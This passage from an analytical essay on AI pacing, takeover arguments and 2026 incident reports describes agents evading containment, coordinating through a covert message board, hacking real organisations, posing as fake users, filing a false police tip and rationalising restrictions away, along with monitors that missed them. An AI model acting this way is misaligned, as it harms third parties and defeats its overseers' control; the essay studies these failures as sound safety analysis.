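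Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter still understated the problem. He objected that "security measures" and "oversight" make the problem sound tractable, when neither would restrain a machine that was improving its own intelligence. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and necessary to get so many signatures. That seems right, but the signatories did not specify what would trigger a slowdown or who would decide on one, and a company can endorse the letter without changing anything it does.

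### What Amodei proposed

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that developers must improve their models more slowly. In 2023, he had thought this made little sense because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Using them to learn about dangerous agents would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argued that researchers can learn plenty from current models, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

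One reason he changed his mind was that AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The other reason was the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and sacrificed themselves for the group. They did little economic damage, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

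Amodei had come to expect danger sooner without expecting adequate safeguards any sooner. Someone who doubts the six-to-twelve-month figure can still accept part of his case, since he also wants time for public debate about how to use AI. But that reason was just as good in 2023, so he may have been too quick to dismiss a slowdown then.

He proposed that each company admit outside evaluators, that companies and governments in democracies agree on standards and limits on speed, and that those governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting outside evaluators. The other steps depended on other companies and governments, and he noted that competitors may need government support even to coordinate lawfully.

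In the same month, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws that had already passed asked frontier developers to work together on pacing AI development. Their letter, on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), said that coordinated efforts of this kind were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe".

By November, Amodei wanted Congress to act. He still believed in what he calls a "race to the top", in which a careful company pulls others along. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new employees who came because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in it. But this works on companies that want the same recruits, and he conceded that it could not be a complete solution. In a passage that appears in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles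 for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), he wrote that a single company that cuts corners can endanger everyone even if most of the others operate safely.

He proposed five principles for a federal law that would cover only companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
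2. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would test frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access an employee has.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement. For example, a company might have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
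5. Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

Whether a law covers internal use matters a great deal. OpenAI's agents got out during an evaluation, so a law limited to products on sale would not have applied to the incident that changed Amodei's mind.

Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with both, and with Amodei's view that liability alone is not enough. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little extra reason to avoid a catastrophe that would cost far more than that. Mowshowitz was less impressed by the race to the top, because he thought that Anthropic, by staying in front, also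 encourages others to race towards superintelligence. He considered even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he wrote that the 14-day offer amounted to slowing to 85 km/h when the driver needed to stop.

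Häggström assumes that six more generations of models lie between the start of runaway self-improvement and extremely dangerous capabilities, which he considers optimistic. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, roughly the low end of the year or two that Amodei wanted. Both totals are probably too high, because older models could keep doing research during each wait. On these assumptions, the legal version is a serious proposal, while the voluntary one is mostly a demonstration.

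### What the extra time is for

Extra time helps only if people do something useful with it. The economics newsletter Noahpinion gives better alignment and better security around biological laboratories as examples of how to use it. Carlsmith focuses on two uses that bear on control. Researchers need time to find ways to make the next generation of systems safe (safety progress) and to find out whether they have succeeded (risk evaluation). Without restraint, a company may reach the next generation before it has done either.

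AI systems can do much of this work, and Carlsmith thinks they will have to, because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. But even many automated researchers would need time to run experiments, and somebody has to check that they are trustworthy. He therefore prefers restraint that applies again at each new level of ability, with a real way to earn permission to continue, and rejects one long pause in which people solve alignment for good.

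Carlsmith also thinks opponents should say what they would do if humanity could survive only by slowing down. If they have no answer, he writes, then in those cases "our plan is to die". This is a fair question for people who admit that such cases are realistic, but it has no force against someone like Newport, who thinks the whole danger is a fairy tale. It also doesn't settle how long a delay is worth having, and Carlsmith himself criticises advocates who would insist on proof before lifting one.

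### Who gains from the rules

Dave Karpf, who often dissects technology executives' manifestos, agrees that an unregulated commercial race is likely to produce the worst outcomes. But Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Rules that keep companies in their current positions benefit the leader. Amodei's September essay gives some support to the suspicion that his call was self-interested, since he promised time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

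A month later, Politico obtained a confidential draft of legislation proposed by Anthropic. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A high threshold may be sensible, but it looks worse when chosen by a company that would be subject to the rule.

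Amodei replies that small companies would be exempt and that public agencies would make the decisions. Carlsmith adds that a domestic regulator does not have to control any AI itself, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. This answers Karpf's complaint about who sets the pace, but it offers less to newcomers, which would bear the full cost of the rules once they reached the frontier.

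In the 2013 race model, fewer teams usually means less danger, so entrenchment could make loss of control less likely. But it would also concentrate power. Carlsmith takes that concern seriously, especially if countries merge their AI development into one international project or one country forces restraint on the others. People who fear a few powerful companies or governments more than they fear uncontrolled agents can reasonably reject rules that reduce the number of developers.

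### Whether slowing helps rivals abroad

Amodei notes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Waiting periods that delay them by 12 to 18 months could therefore erase that lead. He would prevent this by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, cutting off China's remote access to data centres, protecting companies' secrets and cracking down on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). The plan works only if these measures slow China about as much as the rules slow the United States, or if China agrees to slow down too.

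Chips are the easiest part to control, because very few companies can make the best ones and large data centres are hard to hide. Improvements in algorithms are much harder. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. Research might slow in a pause because experiments need computing power too, but automation could speed it up. He concludes that a large coalition could probably prevent anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years, but he is much less confident about decades.

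Permission to continue development is also harder to grant under an international agreement than under domestic rules. A company can show its methods to a domestic regulator in confidence, but if the United States had to show them to an international body with Chinese staff, it would assume they had leaked. This is one reason Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic rules, although they don't restrain less careful developers abroad.

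Racing could still be dangerous, because a lead is worth very little if the leading country loses control of its own agents. The objection is strongest for people who think that the risk of losing control is small and that authoritarian governments would use advanced AI to dominate others.

### Whether early rules miss the danger

Lawmakers who act early have to guess which dangers will matter. In Amodei's own account, the models people could have studied in 2023 lacked the abilities that worry him now. Similarly, a law based on Kapoor and Narayanan's early expectations might not have adequately covered hacking.

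Supporters can reply that most of the five principles do not require Congress to predict a particular failure. Evaluators who work inside a company can report a problem that nobody had thought of when the law passed. Shah also wants outside auditors, so the two camps are closer on this than you would expect from their forecasts.

The objection applies more strongly to the speed limit and the capability thresholds. Officials would have to decide when one model is "significantly" more capable than another. A model could also stay below a general threshold while being unusually good at breaking into computers. Carlsmith would let the standards change with the evidence. This would help keep the rules up to date but leave more to the judgement of regulators and evaluators, who would still have to recognise a dangerous model when its developer had not.

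## The case that control may be lost before safeguards are ready

Rules and extra time help only if someone can recognise a dangerous system while people can still stop it, and only if the extra time is long enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that anyone will recognise the danger in time. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of the future of AI, thinks safeguards need more years than one country can safely wait alone. Jan Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could lose control even of well-behaved AI systems by handing over so much work that companies and governments no longer need people. These arguments rest on different premises, so an answer to one may not answer the others.

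### When trial and error stops working

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares, its president, accept that engineers usually make things safe by letting them fail, finding out why and trying again. They think this works for AI only until a system can defeat an attempt to switch it off or retrain it. From then on, an agent with the wrong goals can stop its developer from correcting them, so the developer's methods have to work the first time. Developers may have run thousands of tests by then, but only on systems too weak to prevent correction. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but cannot bring back for repairs.

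People who make this case expect training methods to fail because training rewards what a system does, whatever its reasons. Evolution gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar supplied energy, and people later invented sweeteners that supply none. Training could likewise leave an agent wanting something that went along with high scores in training but has little to do with what people want. This difference might not matter while the agent has few options. An agent that understands its situation might also hide the difference until it no longer needs to.

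MIRI quotes Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote in 2023, when both worked at OpenAI, that people would not be able to supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, so the techniques of the time would stop working. As an example of how developers fix failures now, MIRI describes what happened after Elon Musk's company xAI told its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could support. Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and Musk adjusted the instructions but complained that the problem lay in the underlying model. When users raised controversial subjects, Grok would also search for earlier statements by Musk, xAI or itself, and xAI eventually had to instruct it to stop. This is good evidence that developers patch faults they don't understand. But xAI could still patch Grok, so the example is little evidence of what would happen with systems that resist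 correction.

The argument depends most on a sharp line between systems that people can correct and systems that can stop people from correcting them. Shah's account of gradual progress suggests the line is blurrier. An agent may be able to break out of a virtual machine long before it could defeat a company's security team, let alone a government, so people would get many tries at controlling agents that resist a little. The Hugging Face break-in was one such try. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can also use older models, whose behaviour they know, to monitor newer ones.

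Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if AI agents become more capable in small steps, one of those steps will produce an agent that could win a conflict with humans, and nobody knows in advance which one. The agents just before that step may have behaved well only because they would have lost. AI overseers do not solve this problem, because developers would then need to know that the overseers are on their side.

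If they are right, passing tests cannot prove that a powerful system is safe. For their book's title to be true, nearly every set of goals that training might produce would also have to lead a superintelligence to kill everyone. People disagree about how much evidence today's systems provide on this point. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a discussion between the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, where one important disagreement was how much it matters that current AI systems mostly seem nice.

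In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei complained that some prominent voices in 2023 and 2024 had called for "extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". He named nobody, but his complaint is a natural objection to a book that calls for a worldwide halt. The reply is that if the decisive evidence is an agent nobody can stop, waiting for it means acting too late. That is a fair point about the final failure, but it makes the theory hard to test, and Amodei himself changed his mind after a much smaller failure. How often smaller failures come early enough to help is a separate factual question.

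MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes how a halt might work. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. People could keep using today's AI systems.

### Paul Christiano's warning

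Christiano is harder to dismiss as a lifelong pessimist. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. He led alignment research at OpenAI and helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. In September 2026 he joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

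In November he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant a situation where AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and a person who wanted to stop them would have as much chance as one person against the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow development, but thought the risk would still be exceptionally high if they did.

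His reason is that developers train agents by rewarding high scores, which is different from teaching them to help people, and that agents are learning to game the scoring. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his main example, the Claude agent that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing. To complete its task, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainers got in the way, it created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code. It also broke into a maintainer's email.

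Shah argued that pursuing a high score is different from wanting to control the world. Christiano worries that pursuing a score could lead a capable enough system to seek that control, because people who can correct the system can also lower its score. The GitHub case is a small example of this, since the agent came into conflict with the maintainers only when they became an obstacle.

The other half of Christiano's reason is the speed of AI progress. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that once AI systems fully automate AI research, algorithms could improve more in the next six months than they have since 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He thought full automation could take from several months to several years. Such rapid progress would make alignment harder just as mistakes became more damaging.

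People might also struggle to respond together. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports an expert's warning that an AI system could recruit human allies and play people off against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power.

Christiano's numbers deserve less weight than his reasons. In 2023 he put the chance of a takeover in which many or most people die at 10 to 20%, with no deadline (Fortune, 2023). In September 2026 he estimated a 4% risk of losing control within a year and 15% within three. By mid-November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that hundreds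 of recent mathematical results by AI systems had influenced him. The coin-flip estimate applies only to development at full speed, so it does not contradict the lower figures. Still, his one-year estimate is rough. It more than doubled in about two months, and he had warned in September that his figures were neither precise nor stable.

He does not think the problem is hopeless. In Patel's summary of his view in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, but he hopes AI systems will find a solution while they are improving themselves.

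### How many years the work takes

Even if developers can learn to control each new generation of agents through trial and error, they may need more time than they have. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, thinks a few extra months will not be nearly enough. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he said that the path to superintelligence will probably include several changes of method and many training runs. If developers have to stop and redo some of these, the delays add up. Safe systems may also take longer to train.

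He was not sure that human researchers could solve alignment even in a decade. He found it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking at a hundred times human speed, would solve it in a few years. So the forecast depends less on how hard alignment is than on how soon people can trust AI systems to do the research.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, uses a story to recommend a response to this risk. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China agree to slow down, and it arrives in 2040.

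The plan does not require the two countries to trust each other. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how it would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Because so few companies make the best AI chips, the two governments can decide who receives new ones. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for giant data centres, and the authors think the governments could find about 98.5% of these chips. The chips go into data centres that both sides can inspect. The governments then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, and pause in the mid-2030s when AI systems are about as able as the best human experts.

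Under the plan, those systems would do most of the alignment research during the pause. People would keep them in data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor them. Alexander concedes that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, which is why the plan is to stop before building one.

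Amodei and the project agree that AI should slow down but disagree about how much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reads Amodei's November essay as implying that the right choices within the United States could make the risk very small, though Amodei doesn't quite say so. Lifland thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years of slowdown. American companies lead China by a year at most, so a long slowdown probably requires an agreement with China.

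Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The project would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to persuade China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the project would restart development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

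In the project's modelling, Amodei's main proposal has a modest effect. Requiring companies by law to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months, and AI systems that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These delays are far shorter than the 12 to 18 months that come from adding up six waits. The estimates also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. They are medians with wide ranges, but even if they are several times too low, the delay would fall well short of many years.

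*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, gives example figures for what the United States could achieve alone, and stresses that they are highly uncertain. It puts the chance of an irreversible takeover at 75% if the country goes at full speed, and at about 40% under careful rules that still keep it ahead of China. On these figures, Amodei's approach would remove nearly half of the danger, which is well worth doing, but would leave a risk that people would not accept from any other technology.

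A small monthly limit can be misleading because the risk accumulates. The same example allows each of three companies a takeover risk of about 1% a month. If those risks are independent, the combined risk reaches 40% in about 17 months (1 − 0.99⁵¹ ≈ 0.40).

A critic can use Kokotajlo's own reasoning to question whether the delay must last years. If a billion fast AI researchers could do the job in a few years, perhaps a somewhat larger or faster workforce could do it in a few months. Then a delay no longer than the American lead might be enough. Kokotajlo answers that thinking faster does not remove the need to run experiments and redo failed training runs. Above all, researchers first have to establish that the AI workforce is honest, because some catastrophic faults will not show up in any test they can run. His case for delay therefore depends partly on the same hidden failures that worry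 Yudkowsky and Soares, but it requires only that these failures slow progress, not that they make it impossible.

Erdil's forecast poses a different problem for the plan, because if he is right, people will probably get most of the extra decade without a treaty. His median date for full automation is 2040, the same year superintelligence would be built under Plan A. According to Patel, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI systems will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. The two still agreed that a 20% chance is high enough to need a serious plan.

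It is doubtful that countries could carry out Plan A. The authors put the chance of it or something like it happening at 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks that even then there would be about a 15% chance of catastrophe. Alexander points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A deal also cannot last forever, because hidden chips could eventually support a secret project and better algorithms would let people train dangerous systems on ordinary university computers.

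If safety really requires an unlikely treaty, these low odds are a reason to expect safeguards to come too late, as Kokotajlo does. He told Axios' *First look* that he still thought it worth recommending what would actually be good. But he has changed his mind about the order of events. In August he told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that serious domestic rules should probably come first, because they are easier to pass and would make a deal with China more likely.

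### Losing control by delegating

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could solve alignment on schedule and still lose control, even if no agent deceives or attacks anyone.

One argument is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Culture depends on human writers and audiences. If AI systems can do all this work more cheaply, institutions lose much of their reason to serve people. Citizens can still vote and buy things, but their votes have less effect when governments no longer depend on their labour, and their purchases have less effect when they have little income of their own.

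A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a strong interest in a healthy and educated workforce. If most of its revenue later comes from a few companies that run AI systems, it has more reason to please those companies. Kokotajlo also worries about this change, and says governments have less incentive to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". The companies can then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, so when citizens lose power in one area, it becomes harder for them to resist losing it in others.

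Each step toward losing control can be sensible by itself. A bank lets an agent approve small loans because it makes fewer mistakes than the staff, then lets it approve larger loans, then lets another agent write the lending policy. Its competitors do the same or lose business. Nobody can point to the day the bank's managers lost control. They could still switch the agents off, but they couldn't run the bank without them.

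The most important premise here is that institutions look after people mainly because they need people's work and cooperation. That seems too cynical as a complete account. Rich countries support many people who cannot work, and voters can make laws that protect them. People would also have capable AI advisers, which could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise. It would be strange if everyone had an honest and brilliant adviser and people still drifted into powerlessness.

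Kulveit and colleagues reply that people can understand a problem and still be unable to stop it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that restricts AI may fall behind its neighbours. Property and voting rights offer only partial protection, since they depend on governments that may no longer need the people who hold those rights. This resembles the argument about racing developers, but it covers the whole economy, so a law for a few frontier developers would not prevent the loss of control.

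The argument is probably the weakest on timing, because slow change leaves room for elections, strikes and new laws, and nobody has yet observed the whole process in any country. Better alignment also helps less with this problem than with the others. In Plan A's scenario, for example, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037, and the rest live on a government dividend. Around 2040, governments give AI systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people continue to decide ordinary policy. Plan A would spread AI across many companies and countries to stop anyone from abusing this arrangement. But people would still rely on institutions that no longer needed their labour, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

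### Openly released models

Most of the plans so far assume that a developer keeps control of its model. Some developers instead publish their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model without the developer's monitoring or access limits, or train it further so that it stops refusing harmful requests. If the developer later discovers a serious fault, it cannot recall the copies.

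The best open models have tended to trail the best closed ones by months. So when a careful company learns to control a dangerous new model, people elsewhere may soon have a similarly capable model without safeguards. The company could warn the world in the meantime, but governments would have to agree that the danger was real and stop every developer from publishing such a model, because a single release would defeat the ban.

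Keeping a model private does not fully solve this, because people leak and steal models. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA language model with selected researchers, and somebody posted the weights publicly within about a week. Christiano told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. Constantin reports that Christiano wants both companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which could take 6 to 12 months. Otherwise, an adversary could steal the work and pull ahead as soon as the companies slowed down for safety. Christiano admitted that few people share this view.

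Some safety researchers are less worried about open models because the leading companies will still have the strongest systems. If those companies control their models well, they can use them to find security holes before weaker uncontrolled agents do and to help stop agents that cause trouble. This argument is good as long as the careful companies are well ahead and defending a system is not much harder than attacking it. Pacing weakens it, though, because slowing down only the leading companies gives open models time to catch up.

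Plan A deals with open models by controlling the chips. Companies would publish almost everything about how they train their models but keep the weights secret, and inspectors would watch any data centre that could train or run a powerful system. That could prevent new open models from becoming dangerous for some years. It would do little about a dangerous model that somebody had already published, especially if people learned to run it on computers too small for inspectors to find.

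## Whether failures show up early enough to be corrected

A warning sign is a visible failure small enough for people to survive and learn from. Shah expects many of these before anything disastrous. People who want rules and extra time mostly expect them too, but they doubt that companies will respond quickly and thoroughly when nobody outside can check. Yudkowsky and Soares think early failures will stop being a guide once agents are capable enough to hide their goals. The slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe might produce no incident.

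AI agents misbehaved often in 2026, but almost everyone expected that, so it is weak evidence about whether safeguards will come in time. How long the failures went unnoticed and whether the repairs fixed their causes matter more.

### OpenAI's agents, April to July

OpenAI staff said at the Black Hat security conference that the events leading up to the Hugging Face break-in began in May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's August technical report goes back further, to 20 April, when agents first left a file of their own in an internal store of software packages.

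On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using online documents, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried to get online and failed. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file and left a note in the package store asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so the store came to serve as a message board. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet without permission. An OpenAI team saw some of this around the same time.

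On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym. They saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the test. On 4 July, the agents' activity overwhelmed the store and it went down. Staff then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff rebuilt the store, closed the security holes they had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet early the next day.

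Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, looking for answers to their test. They ran code on its live systems and downloaded four private collections of source code. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that Hugging Face's own security team detected and stopped the activity there. The company announced the breach on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents only on 20 July, after another internal alert on 19 July. By then the agents also had administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the activity.

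The repair in early July suggests that developers don't always fix the cause of a failure. OpenAI had closed the route the agents were using, but the research model had trained while the message board was open. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs, it found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply. Training had rewarded agents that got results through such communication, so closing one route did not remove the tendency.

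The review also found that one cause was tasks no model had ever solved, which should be easier to remove. ExploitGym had 198 of these among its 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. Agents that could not succeed honestly kept going and looked for another way. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI has since restricted its research systems' access to the internet and extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to training and testing. It says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the break-in, and its staff let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This rule may therefore matter more than the extended monitoring.

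### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. It began on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were doing hacking exercises with fictional targets. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing contractor had left the connection open.

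Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used what it collected to enter a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded the target was real. The earliest of these incidents was in April. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

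The search had missed a fourth case because it left out a set of test runs that also turned out to have internet access. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic found the case seven months later, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A fault that takes this long to find can easily persist into later models. By August, Anthropic had already trained Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and both had been involved in break-ins of their own.

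Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. This is some reassurance about similar break-ins, but the search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it provides little evidence about failures that leave no such signs.

Anthropic also misjudged the incidents at first. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had said they thought they were in a simulation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers a critic's complaint that the company told Congress much the same thing in a letter it later walked back.

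On 9 September Anthropic revised its view. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, giving it clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. The correction took six weeks, which is fast for an investigation, but anyone who designed a remedy in July would have focused on the faulty internet connection.

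Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company has since added tests based on the incidents. In a re-creation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is a clear improvement, but 30% is still high for something that would be a crime if a person did it.

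Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor that blocks a dangerous action as it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic tested its live monitors on records of the incidents, they reliably caught this behaviour. Another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing the part of training that rewards models for high scores.

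### Other companies, and a police tip

Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026). The problem is hard to blame on one careless team because it affected four frontier developers. Developers seem to have trusted the containment around their hacking tests for longer than their models' abilities justified.

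The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate case on 4 August, which includes the GitHub episode that worried Christiano. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice at the time but no longer is.

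The tests in those cases all involved hacking, but the false tip to the Philadelphia police came from a much more ordinary task. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming it might have seen someone in the area. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

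The police knew nothing about Claude's false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found that the tip had gone to spam and that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. They called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic disclosed the tip two days later, along with several other cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says Claude had also run commands on an outside server and obtained data that required payment or permission. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. The company judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins. It described most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

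OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent so that it would not give up at the first obstacle in a long task. The fault is harder to fix than a badly configured network because developers want agents to get past some obstacles and respect others, and the difference often depends on what a person would have wanted.

Anthropic said it was changing its training. It also suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Bot Mutiny reports that the suspension will last until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". Cutting off access is probably the most dependable of the year's fixes because it works however the model behaves. But customers use Claude on the live internet, so Anthropic will have to find another way to learn how its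 models behave there.

### How long the failures went unnoticed

These are the delays for the incidents with known dates.

| Failure | Began | Who noticed, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet without permission | By 26 May | An OpenAI team, around the same time | Short, but the tests continued |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Up to 5 days; 9 days |
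| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | Anthropic, in August | 6 to 8 months |
| Three other Claude models break into outside systems | April, for the earliest | Anthropic, on 24 July | About 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 submits a false police tip | 18 July | Police, on 7 October, when Anthropic told them | 81 days |

Delays like these are tolerable when the damage is small and doesn't grow. They would be much worse with the agents Amodei feared in September, which he thought might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. A developer that needs three months to notice a break-in could lose much of that time before starting on a remedy.

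The table also leaves out every failure that nobody has noticed. The true average delay is therefore probably longer than the table suggests.

### A fix that hid the fault

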